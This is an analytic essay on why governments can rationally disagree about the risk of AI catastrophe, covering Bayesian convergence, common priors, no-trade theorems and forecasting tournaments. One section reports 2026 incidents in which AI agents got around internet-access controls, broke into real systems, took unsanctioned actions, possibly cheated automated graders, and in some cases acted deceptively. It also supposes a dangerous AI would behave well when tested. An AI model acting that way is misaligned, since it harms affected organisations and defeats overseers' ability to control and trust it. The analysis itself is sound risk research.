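People agree on probabilities most easily when they can count past cases. Two insurers with the same long record of house fires will estimate much the same rate if both believe the underlying causes are stable, a condition Hédoin notes for repeated events generally. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes. Anyone who wants a rate has to estimate it from other events, and so faces the comparison-class problem of deciding which events are similar enough.

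Suppose Government B regards advanced AI as one more new technology. It lists 18 earlier technologies of comparable importance and finds that none led to a disaster for every power. Government A regards advanced AI as the arrival of a more capable species. It lists eight such arrivals and finds that two ended in disaster for the species already there. Both then apply Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates that an event seen in s of n past cases has a probability of (s + 1) / (n + 2) of occurring in the next one. B gets 1/20, or 5%, and A gets 3/10, or 30%. These lists are invented, but two governments could reach very different estimates in this way while using the same method and agreeing on the historical facts.

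A government could also combine the comparisons. If it gives the species comparison a weight of w, its estimate is

0.30w + 0.05(1 − w).

A weight of 80% gives an estimate of 25%, and a weight of 20% gives 10%. The weight now acts as a prior. More history would change the figures within each class: if B found another 20 harmless technologies, its 5% would fall to 2.5%. But counting cases cannot settle the weight, because it depends on which similarities matter. People can design and test AI systems as they do other technologies, but AI systems might also pursue their own goals and outthink the people in charge, which no earlier technology could do.

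Several of the arguments are weaker for an AI catastrophe. Savage liked to say that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations, but there are no observations of an AI catastrophe, and the first might come too late to be useful. Aumann's point about expert advice is also somewhat weaker. Experts can explain how AI systems work, but none has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes, so a government can't use past accuracy to decide whose estimate to trust. Uniqueness is less useful too, because even if there is only one rational estimate, the governments have no agreed way to find it.

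Even an agreed method for choosing comparison classes might not be enough, because the risk depends partly on what the governments do. Hédoin makes this argument about social events in general. B's estimate of the risk affects how cautiously B builds, which affects the actual danger. A therefore has to guess whether B is using the agreed method. If A doubts it, A can't expect the method alone to give the right estimate.

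The lack of past cases does not weaken the other arguments. Wishful thinking is still a fault, and probably more dangerous when there is no record to correct it, so Savage and Aumann could both object to a government whose estimate of the risk falls whenever it takes the lead in the race. The exchange between Gul and Aumann does not concern frequencies, and neither does Hanson's argument. Hanson's own example, the size of the universe, also has no past cases to count.

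Hanson's argument may matter more for AI than for most subjects. The origin of a prior often makes little difference when evidence is plentiful, but evidence about AI catastrophe is scarce, so much of the gap between 30% and 5% could come from which comparison each government finds natural. If a government can explain its choice only by pointing to its own political history, it has some reason to move towards its rival's estimate. How far it should move is unclear, and Hanson's theorem doesn't favour the average of the two estimates, 17.5%, over any other number.

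## Does seeing the same evidence bring estimates together?

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, but researchers have often observed AI systems misbehaving in tests. If Governments A and B watch the same tests for long enough, it might stop mattering whether they started with the same prior. Economists often defend the common prior assumption this way. The argument works when both governments know what a test result means, but it can fail badly when they are even slightly unsure.

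### Savage's argument

Savage claimed that people with different priors reach similar conclusions after enough observations. *An Approach to Consensus and Certainty with Increasing Evidence* (2012) gives two conditions under which this holds. People must agree on which hypotheses have zero probability and on how probable each observation is under each hypothesis.

Suppose AI is either dangerous, meaning that it will eventually cause a catastrophe, or safe. Both governments are certain that AI systems will misbehave in 60% of tests if AI is dangerous and in 40% if it is safe. Each bad result multiplies both governments' odds of danger by 1.5, and each good result divides them by 1.5. If 60% of the tests go badly, the estimates of 30% and 5% change like this:

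| Tests | Bad results | A's estimate | B's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 5% |
| 20 | 12 | 68% | 21% |
| 50 | 30 | 96% | 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 99.9% | 99.4% |

The gap nearly doubles over the first 20 tests and then closes, although A's odds remain about eight times B's.

A result is correct if it is bad when AI is dangerous or good when AI is safe. The governments can come to agree even if they expect different rates of correct results. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) shows that agreement still follows if each government is certain of its own rate and both rates are above one half. For example, A could be certain that 60% of results will be correct, and B that 80% will be.

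The weak point is the assumption that both governments are certain of the 60% and 40% figures. Suppose 75% of the tests go badly, which neither hypothesis predicts. Both governments will still conclude that AI is dangerous, since 75% is closer to 60% than to 40%. But even after a million tests, they will keep forecasting a 60% chance that the next one goes badly and put the difference down to luck. A real government would surely start to wonder whether it had misunderstood the tests.

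### Agreeing about the next observation

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general result in 1962. If two people with different priors watch the same sequence of observations, and neither rules out anything the other thinks possible, their forecasts of the rest of the sequence will come together. Aumann's theorem instead concerns people who share a prior but have different evidence.

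Blackwell and Dubins proved that the two people's probabilities come together in a strong sense. Across all events that could happen in the rest of the sequence, however complicated, the largest gap between their probabilities shrinks to zero. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time, where one initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%. (A related theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, but the behaviour is the same.) After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are about one percentage point apart. The largest gap, which concerns the share of heads in the very long run, has fallen only from 99 points to 23.

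Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, describe the condition as agreement about which events are possible. It fails if A is certain that exactly 60% of tests will go badly in the long run and B is certain of 40%. Each rules out what the other considers inevitable, so their forecasts will never move. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) proves that two priors drawn at random, under a very broad definition of "random", will almost surely conflict in this way. But governments don't draw their priors at random. Two governments that treat test results as independent draws at an unknown rate, and leave every rate open, will meet the condition.

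*Convergence of opinions* (2023) proves that if two forecasters' predictions don't converge, a gambler can discredit at least one of them by betting successfully against that forecaster's predictions.

The theorem's main limitation for governments is that it concerns future observations, whereas governments want to know whether AI is dangerous, which they can't observe directly. Two governments could agree exactly on how many future tests will go badly and still disagree about whether a catastrophe is coming. The 2006 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues gives the example of experts who had access to the same data but disagreed about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Agreeing on how often news of such weapons would appear could not have settled whether they existed. People who believed the weapons existed presumably dismissed contrary evidence from inspectors as biased.

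### When nobody is sure what a test means

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, keep Savage's two possible states, dangerous and safe, and both governments still see every test result. The one change is that neither government is sure how often AI systems would misbehave in each state. Each government has a probability density f_D for the long-run rate of bad results if AI is dangerous, and another, f_S, for the rate if it is safe. Both densities are above zero at every rate, so neither government rules out any rate in either state. Each also knows the other's prior and densities, so private information doesn't cause their disagreement.

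After enough tests, both governments know the long-run rate of bad results, which we can call ρ. The order of the results adds nothing, so the whole record amounts to a single piece of evidence, namely that the rate is ρ. Bayes' rule then gives

long-run odds of danger = prior odds × f_D(ρ) / f_S(ρ).

In Savage's set-up, the likelihood ratio for the whole record grows without limit and overwhelms any prior. Here it settles at a finite number.

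Suppose both governments start at 10%, and 60% of the tests go badly. They have these beliefs about how likely the long-run rate was to fall between 50% and 70%, with the probability spread evenly across that range:

| | If AI is dangerous | If AI is safe | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government A** | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| **Government B** | 10% | 20% | 1/2 |

A and B interpret misbehaviour in tests differently, and neither view is absurd. A thinks dangerous systems would misbehave often and safe ones rarely. B thinks a dangerous system would be clever enough to behave well during a test, so frequent, visible misbehaviour suggests a clumsy system whose faults engineers can find and fix.

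A's odds go from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of about 31%. B's go from 1/9 to 1/18, or about 5%. Any number of further tests with the same rate of bad results would leave these estimates unchanged. Both governments now forecast a 60% chance that the next test will go badly, as Blackwell and Dubins would predict, but they remain about 25 points apart on whether AI is dangerous.

They began with the same estimate, though their full priors differed, and the shared evidence created the whole gap. The 2006 paper proves that every model of this kind has pairs of starting estimates from which the same evidence is certain to increase the disagreement.

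When a government is unsure how strong a test's evidence is, a bad result may not count as evidence of danger. The 2016 paper gives an example about nuclear inspections. If inspectors find radioactive residue at one site, they have strong evidence of a secret weapons programme, and residue at three sites would probably convince them. But if they find it everywhere in the country, they will start to suspect their instruments. Likewise, if a test found misbehaviour in every AI system, including very simple ones, a sensible government would begin to doubt the test.

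### How little uncertainty it takes

The 2016 paper shows that people who are nearly certain what their test results mean don't always come close to agreeing. So a defender of Savage who accepts all this can't always blame such disagreement on unusual confusion about the tests, as one might with A and B.

Suppose A and B both put the chance that AI is dangerous at 10%, but disagree about how accurate the tests for danger are. A is 99% sure that the share of correct results will be within half a point of 61%, and B is 99% sure that it will be within half a point of 59%. Each leaves a 1% chance that the tests are uninformative, in which case every rate is equally likely. Then 61% of the tests go badly. A expected this rate if AI was dangerous and 39% if it was safe, so A considers the result about 9,900 times as likely if AI is dangerous, and raises its estimate to 99.9%. B expected 59% if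 AI was dangerous or 41% if it was safe. Since 61% fits neither, B concludes that the tests are uninformative and stays at 10%.

A could have foreseen this. Before the first test, A is about 99% sure that it will learn the truth and B will not, and B is equally sure that it will learn the truth and A will not. Reducing the remaining 1% of doubt only makes each more certain that the other will fail to learn.

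The example is extreme, because a government that expected 59% and saw 61% would more sensibly decide that it had been slightly wrong. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for every model in which people are certain what the evidence means, at least one way of adding a tiny amount of doubt produces substantial and lasting disagreement, but they don't claim that every way does. They also show that the two sides can still fail to agree when a higher rate of bad results never lowers anyone's estimate of danger, although they are then no longer almost certain that they will disagree.

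Whether the governments still agree depends on how each one treats a surprising result. That depends on the tails of its densities, meaning how quickly they fall away from the rate it expected. Suppose A expects 75% of test results to be correct and B expects 65%. If 75% of the tests then go badly, A becomes almost certain that AI is dangerous. For B, the result is 10 points above the 65% it expected if AI was dangerous, and 40 points above the 35% it expected if AI was safe.

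If B's densities are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points, its likelihood ratio is about 1,800 and its estimate rises from 10% to 99.5%. The two governments then practically agree, and narrower bell curves would bring them even closer. But if B's densities fall only as the inverse square of the distance, its likelihood ratio is (40/10)², or 16, and its estimate rises only to 64%. The ratio is still 16 in the limit as these densities narrow. In general, agreement returns as uncertainty vanishes if the densities have thin tails, like those of a bell curve, but not if they have fat tails, which fall as a power of the distance.

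Fat tails are probably the better description of how governments think about AI. They arise when someone is unsure about their own model, for example when they believe that errors follow a bell curve but don't know how wide it is. Governments probably can't be confident about the error rate of tests for a catastrophe that has never occurred. However, fat tails cause little disagreement if the two sides expected nearly the same thing. If B had expected 74% instead of 65%, its likelihood ratio would have been about 2,400, and its estimate would have risen to 99.6%.

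Agreement can also be temporary. In one of the paper's calculations, two people start with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and are unsure about the tests only to about one part in a thousand. The expected gap between them shrinks at first, but after about 30 observations it begins to grow quickly and eventually approaches 5/9, wider than the initial 1/3. Both people interpret a high or low rate in the same way, and a few dozen results are enough to tell which it is. They disagree about what neighbouring rates mean, but only a long record can tell those rates apart. The more certain they are about the tests, the longer the agreement lasts. So even if two governments' estimates of AI catastrophe came together over several years, they could still separate later.

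### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026 the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic published a series of reports about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking actions that nobody had authorized. Any government can read these reports, so they are shared evidence in the sense used here.

In July, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called this a "warning shot". Government A could add that an OpenAI team had noticed some of the unauthorized activity in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance. Government B could reply, citing the same report, that an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring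 led to the discovery, that customer data was unaffected, and that the company then strengthened its safeguards.

By mid-October OpenAI had disclosed 19 incidents. Most happened in May or June, and Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks training may have rewarded this kind of behaviour, since a model still gets its reward when the automated grader misses its cheating, and so becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI says it has improved its grading and extended its monitoring. The known incidents could be the ones that a flawed process happened to reveal, if Bengio is right, or early faults that won't recur, if OpenAI's fixes work.

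Anthropic's incidents are just as ambiguous. Its models gained access to real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. In July, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the first explanation, that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to a security failure and also to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic reported that the models had kept to the exercises they were given and had never tried to hide what they did. But when researchers edited a record of one incident to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model still attacked the targets.

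People who follow AI closely also draw opposite conclusions from the same disclosure. When OpenAI described problems with an unreleased model it was using internally, one employee wrote that it "bodes quite well for safety" that the company had withdrawn a popular system for more testing. Zvi Mowshowitz replied on the blog thezvi that a developer who keeps patching one problem after another is "sitting on a time bomb". *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the AI evaluation group METR, lists 25 incidents in which agents both exceeded their authority and acted deceptively, yet concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case it lists.

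The model of Acemoglu and colleagues requires a long-run rate of bad results, and even this is hard to get from the reports. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran 43 tests of an Anthropic model with internet access switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of them, or 21%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million records, most of them from other kinds of work, found four serious incidents and no others as bad. A could accurately cite the first rate and B the second.

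Suppose the governments agree to use the British tests. If the runs were independent, the underlying rate is probably between about 11% and 35%, and a few thousand more runs would narrow that range to one or two percentage points. But the governments still wouldn't know what rate to expect from AI that is heading for catastrophe, or from AI that is not. Developers also choose what to look for and what to publish. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is voluntary, so an increase in reports could mean that systems are getting worse or that the company is searching harder. A rival government may also suspect American companies of exaggerating the danger or playing it down.

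If developers catch faults while they are small, they should also catch them quickly, but in these incidents OpenAI often took months to do so. That delay should probably move B's estimate somewhat towards A's. The lack of serious harm is weaker evidence against A's view, because A may mainly worry about more capable systems that do not exist yet.

### What would force agreement

Evidence would force A's and B's estimates together if they agreed beforehand on what it meant, and if the results expected in one state of the world were nearly impossible in the other. Doctors come close to this when they try a diagnostic test on patients known to have a disease and on others known not to have it. AI researchers can similarly build systems with a deliberate hidden fault, count how often a test detects it, and publish the rate. Two governments could run such trials together, if they had a channel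 for it, and would then have good reason to agree on the likelihood ratio for that fault.

Trying the test on an AI system known to have caused a catastrophe would help, but there is no such system. The governments might agree that a test detects 90% of planted faults and still disagree about whether the faults that matter resemble the planted ones. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly argue that letting people run their own experiments does not remove the disagreement unless the added information resolves the doubt about what the evidence means.

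A catastrophe would settle whether AI is dangerous, but a year without one is only weak evidence that AI is safe. Suppose both governments believe that, if AI is dangerous, the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening in any year in which it has not happened yet. A quiet year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, because it is certain if AI is safe and 90% likely if AI is dangerous. One such year lowers A's estimate from 31% to 29%. Ten in a row lower it to about 13%, and B's from 5% to about 2%.

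Even this slow convergence requires the governments to agree about when the danger would begin. A may think that no catastrophe can happen until AI systems pass some level of ability not yet reached. Quiet years before then are equally likely whether AI is dangerous or safe, so A has no reason to lower its estimate. If B still expects a 10% chance each year, the same quiet decade leaves A at 31% and B at 2%, slightly further apart than they were at the start.

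## Can different priors be told apart from secret information?

Political scientists have argued over this question about war. Two countries that both expect to win might have different secret information or different priors, and an outsider sees only that they disagree. The same is true of Governments A and B, with their estimates of 30% and 5%.

### A dispute about war

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, model two countries that bargain while they fight. The war is a random walk in which each battle moves one country a step closer to victory. The countries start with different priors about which would eventually win.

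A simplified version shows why they fight and why they stop. Suppose the countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. Country A puts its chance of winning at 70%, and Country B puts A's chance at only 40%. A then expects 60 from fighting and B expects 50. There is only 100 to divide, so no peaceful division satisfies both. If p_A and p_B are the two estimates of A's chance, V is the value of the territory and c_A and c_B are the costs, a settlement is possible only if

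(p_A − p_B) × V ≤ c_A + c_B.

Fighting gives both countries evidence. Suppose A's prior is equivalent to having seen A win seven of ten earlier battles, B's is equivalent to having seen A win four of ten, and both treat A's share of battles won as A's chance of winning the war. If they now fight six battles and win three each, A's estimate falls to 10/16, or about 63%, and B's rises to 7/16, or about 44%. If each would still lose 10 points by fighting on, they can settle, because the gap between their estimates is now smaller than their combined loss of 20.

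A longer war would bring the estimates closer still. This fits one of Smith and Stam's results, that disputes after a long war are less likely to lead to fighting than disputes after a short one.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, a comment that the same journal published a year later, reply that a common prior and private information can produce the same disagreement. In their example, two countries watch a distant war in which somebody uses a new weapon. There are six equally likely states. Country A would defeat Country B in states 1 and 2, and the weapon performs as both saw it perform in states 1, 2, 5 and 6. Each country also has its own military history and advisers, which help it to tell some states apart:

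| | States it cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| **Country A** | {1}, {2, 6}, {3, 4, 5} |
| **Country B** | {1, 3}, {2, 5, 6}, {4} |

Let the true state be 2. Both countries know how the weapon performed, but A puts its own chance of winning at 1/2, while B puts A's chance at 1/3. If both then learn that the state is not 6, A is left with only state 2 and becomes certain that it would win. B is left with states 2 and 5 and raises its estimate to 1/2. The gap between their estimates has grown from 17 percentage points to 50.

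In Fey and Ramsay's other example, the two countries start out agreeing. A's groups are now {1}, {3, 4} and {2, 5, 6}, and B's are {1}, {2, 3, 5} and {4, 6}. In state 2, both countries put the probability at 1/3. Then both learn that the state is not 3. A had already ruled that out and stays at 1/3, but B moves to 1/2. So two governments that agree about AI until an incident and disagree after it may still have the same priors.

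However, a frank conversation would end each of these disagreements. In the first example, suppose A tells B that its estimate is 1/2 before anyone rules out state 6. B can then rule out state 5, because A would have been certain of losing there, and B's estimate also becomes 1/2.

Fey and Ramsay acknowledge that this is a problem for explaining war. Rational countries with a common prior would not fight a wasteful war if it were common knowledge that one of them would lose and that both could do better by settling. Fey and Ramsay say it is an open question whether the countries in Smith and Stam's model would have fought if they had shared a common prior. Private information can therefore produce the same disagreement as in that model, but it may not lead to war.

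Their main complaint is that different priors explain nothing. They compare the claim that countries fight because their priors differ to the claim that countries fight because they like fighting. A theorist who assumes a common prior has to say what each country knew, why that knowledge led it to a different estimate, and how fighting brought the estimates together.

Smith and Stam (2006) reply in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* that they wanted to explain how rational opponents who disagree might settle their disagreement during a war, and that different priors are a useful way to study this. That seems a reasonable defence of a model of how wars end. The model is less convincing as an account of why wars begin, because it takes the difference in priors as given.

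### Matching any finite list of beliefs

Fey and Ramsay found private-information explanations for a few particular disagreements. Lipman proved that such an explanation nearly always exists. In any finite model where two players have different priors, each player has beliefs about the world, beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. For any finite number of these levels, a model with a common prior can match all of the players' beliefs.

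Lipman shows this by making copies of the original states and dividing them up differently for each player. Suppose Government A puts the chance of catastrophe at 2/3, Government B puts it at 1/3, and they have no private information, so that their priors differ. The common-prior imitation has eight equally likely states, with a catastrophe in C1 to C4 and none in N1 to N4:

| | States it cannot tell apart | Its estimate |
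|---|---|---|
| **Government A** | C1, C2, N1 | 2/3 |
| | C3, C4, N2 | 2/3 |
| | N3, N4 | 0 |
| **Government B** | C1, N1, N2 | 1/3 |
| | C2, N3, N4 | 1/3 |
| | C3, C4 | 1 |

Suppose the true state is C1. A says 2/3 and B says 1/3, as in the original. A knows that B says 1/3, because B says so in all three states that A considers possible, and B similarly knows that A says 2/3. The imitation fails only at the next level, where A doesn't know that B knows A's figure, because A can't rule out C2, in which B would think that A might say 0.

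Each doubling of the number of states makes the imitation accurate for one more level. Sixteen states give three levels, and about two million give 20. No analyst could question officials 20 levels deep about what they think their rivals think they think, and even if one could, the answers would fit a common prior.

The only requirement is that neither side assigns zero probability to something the other considers possible, and that this is common knowledge. If A were certain that a catastrophe was coming, and certain that B thought it impossible, no common prior could fit their beliefs. Estimates of 30% and 5% don't cause this problem.

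Lipman's result also weakens Fey and Ramsay's complaint. If private information can account for any finite set of beliefs, then saying that two countries have different information explains no more than saying they have different priors, unless someone can specify the information. Fey and Ramsay also count education, culture and life experience as information, which makes it harder to specify.

### Why almost no beliefs fit exactly

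*Most games violate the common priors doctrine* (Nyarko, 2010) seems to prove the opposite. Among all the beliefs that players' types could hold about each other, those that obey the Harsanyi doctrine have measure zero, just as a flat sheet has no volume.

The alarmed and calm governments have four conditional beliefs between them, but a lottery over their types has only three free numbers, since its four probabilities must add up to one. The beliefs that fit a lottery therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and beliefs chosen at random will almost surely not lie on it. With ten governments of two types each, the beliefs have 10,220 free numbers and the lottery has 1,023. Nyarko shows that the ratio of the lottery's free numbers to the beliefs' tends to zero as the number of players grows.

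How demanding the doctrine is depends on which states each player can tell apart. *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012) gives a rule for two players in a finite model. Each player's information sorts the states into groups that the player can't tell apart, and chains of overlapping groups link all the states. Every possible set of beliefs fits a common prior if the two players' groups together outnumber the states by exactly one, but almost none do if there are fewer groups.

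Fey and Ramsay's first example has six states and six groups, one group too few for every set of beliefs to fit a common prior, so the countries' beliefs must meet one condition. Neither country can tell state 2 from state 6, so both must agree on how likely state 2 is relative to state 6. If B thought state 2 even slightly more likely than state 6, while A still thought them equally likely, no common prior would fit.

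Lipman's result and Nyarko's are compatible because Nyarko keeps the list of types fixed and changes the beliefs, while Lipman preserves the beliefs up to some level and adds states until a common prior fits.

The levels of belief about belief are like the decimal places of a number. Almost no number between 0 and 1 has a finite decimal expansion, but for any number you can find one with a finite expansion that matches it to as many places as you like. Similarly, an analyst can check only some levels of belief, and the difference between a common prior and different priors may lie in the rest.

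Lipman warns that players can still behave very differently in two models that match to a great many levels. The difference is clearest in betting.

### The betting test

Milgrom and Stokey prove in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982) that private information alone can't give rational people a reason to trade. Their theorem assumes that the traders don't enjoy risk, that they had already made every trade they wanted before the information arrived, and that they agree on how likely each signal is in each state of the world. If it is then common knowledge that everyone finds a new trade acceptable, nobody strictly gains from it.

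Milgrom and Stokey illustrate it with a bet, adapted here to AI. The next AI system will either escape control or not, and there are five possible patterns of test results. Both governments accept these probabilities:

| Pattern | System escapes | System does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Government A cannot tell pattern 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Government B cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. The true pattern is 3, so A puts the chance of escape at 20/30, or 2/3, and B puts it at 10/30, or 1/3. Somebody proposes that B pay A a dollar if the system escapes, and that A pay B a dollar if it doesn't. Each government expects to gain about 33 cents, until it thinks about why the other would accept:

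1. In pattern 1, B would know the pattern, put the chance of escape at 80%, and refuse.
2. So if A has narrowed the pattern down to 1 or 2 and B accepts, the pattern must be 2, where the chance of escape is only 25%. A should therefore refuse whenever it sees 1 or 2.
3. In pattern 5, A would know the pattern, put the chance of escape at 20%, and refuse. By the same reasoning, B should refuse whenever it sees 4 or 5.
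4. The true pattern is 3, and A knows only that it is 3 or 4. B would refuse in 4, so if B accepts, the pattern is 3 and the chance of escape is 50%. B learns the same thing from A's acceptance.

The bet is now worth nothing to either government, and the slightest dislike of risk would make both decline it.

Now suppose there are no secret tests. A puts the chance of an escape this year at 30%, B puts it at 5%, and both figures are common knowledge. A pays B 15 now, and B promises to pay A 100 if a system escapes this year. A expects to gain 15 and B expects to gain 10. Neither learns anything from the other's acceptance, so both will still want the bet however long they think about it.

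The converse also holds, and Bonanno and Nehring's result on knowing disagreement is one form of it. In finite models, a common prior exists exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that both sides expect to gain. Morris (1994), in *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, and Feinberg (2000), in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors*, independently proved versions of this. Feinberg's version also covers some infinite models.

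*Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) explains Dov Samet's later proof, which uses geometry. The priors consistent with a player's beliefs are all the weighted averages of the beliefs that the player's types hold. These priors form a convex set, one without dents or holes. A common prior is a point in both players' sets. If the sets don't overlap, a flat surface separates them, and the numbers that describe this surface are the payments in a bet that both players want.

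The test can find inconsistencies that are hard to see. Take the alarmed and calm governments again, with the beliefs that no lottery could fit: 60% for an alarmed A and 20% for a calm A that B is alarmed, and 75% for an alarmed B and 50% for a calm B that A is. Now let B make these payments to A, where a minus sign means that A pays B:

| | B alarmed | B calm |
|---|---|---|
| **A alarmed** | 4 | −5 |
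| **A calm** | −14 | 4 |

Each type of A expects to gain 0.4, and each type of B expects to gain 0.5. If calm B's belief goes back to the one third that a lottery allows, calm B expects to lose 1, and no other set of payments would attract all four types.

The betting test can establish that a common prior exists but not what it is (Hellman 2011). *Common Priors and Markov Chains* (Samet 1996) gives a test that does both. One chain starts with A's estimate of the probability that both governments are alarmed, followed by what B expects A's estimate to be, then what A expects B's expectation to be, and so on. A second chain starts with B's estimate. With the beliefs in the last example, the first chain settles at about 37% and the second at about 33%, so there is no common prior. If calm B's belief goes back to one third, both chains settle at 30%, which is the prior probability that both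 are alarmed. This test needs a complete list of each side's possible types, and Lipman's result implies that a longer list could always make the first few steps consistent with a common prior.

Both tests show only whether a single prior *could* have produced the players' beliefs. Hellman and Pintér give an example with five states in which one player's prior assigns 1/5 to each state, while the other's assigns 1/6 to each of three states and 1/4 to each of the remaining two. The second player always learns which of those two groups contains the true state, and then holds exactly the beliefs that equal priors would have produced. Nothing the players do afterwards could reveal that their priors were different.

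### What an analyst can infer

An analyst who knows only that Government A puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 30% and Government B puts it at 5% can't tell whether their priors differ. Learning that each government knows the other's figure, or that an incident everybody saw pushed the figures apart, doesn't help much, because all of this can also happen when the governments share a prior but have secret test results.

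Governments don't trade contracts on AI disasters, so the analyst will rarely see a bet. A contract that paid out after a catastrophe would be worth little to the winner. Agreements between governments can work like bets, but a government might accept one as insurance, to get help when it most needs it. Its acceptance would then reveal nothing about its prior. A government might also accept without thinking hard enough about its rival's motives. In Milgrom and Stokey's example, a government still takes the bet if it only considers whether its rival's private evidence would lead the rival to accept.

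A refusal is also weak evidence, since a government could refuse for political reasons or to protect a secret.

If the governments did bet regularly, the analyst could also learn whether they interpret evidence differently. Milgrom and Stokey show that once people have made all the bets they want, a public announcement leads to new ones only if they assign it different likelihood ratios. Two governments that started from different estimates but read every incident report in the same way would have no new bets to make after a report. They would have new bets to make if one took the report as a warning and the other took it as reassurance.

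A long record of estimates could help too. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) gives an exact condition for when a joint distribution of two people's estimates is possible under a common prior. *No Trade and Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Morris, 2020) derives a version of this condition from the no-trade results. The condition implies that both people's estimates must have the same average under their common prior. Suppose the governments forecast whether each of several hundred AI systems will fail a safety test, and A's forecasts average 30% while B's average 5%. Secret information would be unlikely to explain the gap, unless their common prior was badly wrong about how often each would receive alarming news. Nobody can collect a record like this for catastrophes.

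Disclosure is probably the most useful thing to watch. If the governments show each other their classified tests and both estimates move to about the same figure, secret information was the main cause of the disagreement. If the estimates stay apart, different priors become more likely. Suppose the analyst starts with even odds between the two explanations, and thinks the estimates would have a 30% chance of staying apart if secrets were the cause and a 90% chance if priors were. If the estimates do stay apart, the probability of different priors rises from 50% to 75%. It can't reach 100%, because each government might still be hiding something or might doubt what it was shown. A second exchange that leaves the estimates apart should count for less than the first, since a government that held something back once would probably do so again.

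Whether secret information is a likely explanation also depends on what the disagreement is about. Developers and governments may have unpublished results from tests of existing systems, so secrets could easily explain a disagreement about whether a particular model can evade its controls. They are less likely to explain a disagreement about whether humans could control systems far more capable than any that exist, because nobody has tested such systems.

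Espionage makes an outsider's judgment less reliable. If A's spies steal B's estimate, A can take it into account without B knowing. An outsider might think A has never considered B's estimate, when A has already lowered its own from 40% to 30% because of it.

An analyst inside Government A can ask its officials why they think B is so calm. If they think B has reassuring tests that A hasn't seen, they should already have moved their own estimate towards B's. If they think B has seen nothing new and judges the danger differently, they are treating B as having a different prior or as making a mistake. They could be wrong about why B is calm, but they will act on what they believe.

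## Have forecasters' estimates of AI catastrophe converged?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, paid 22 people to spend two months working through each other's arguments about AI catastrophe. Half of them began with a median estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and finished at 20%. The other half began at 0.10% and finished at 0.12%. Nobody has run a similar experiment in which two governments share everything they know about AI and then compare their estimates.

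The project followed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were either experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organizers rewarded both persuasion and accuracy, but neither group persuaded the other much. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Some readers suspected that the two groups had spent too little time on each other's arguments, and the institute designed the 2023 project partly to test this.

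### The 2023 collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents run a study together and try to agree beforehand on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how theirs worked in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The journal Risk Analysis published the study in December 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

The organizers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, AI safety researchers and others who knew the subject well, whom they expected to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, had recommended or approved the concerned group.

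Every participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics read essays arguing for concern, and most of them also questioned outside experts. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarize the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

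| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Concerned** | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| **Sceptics** | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

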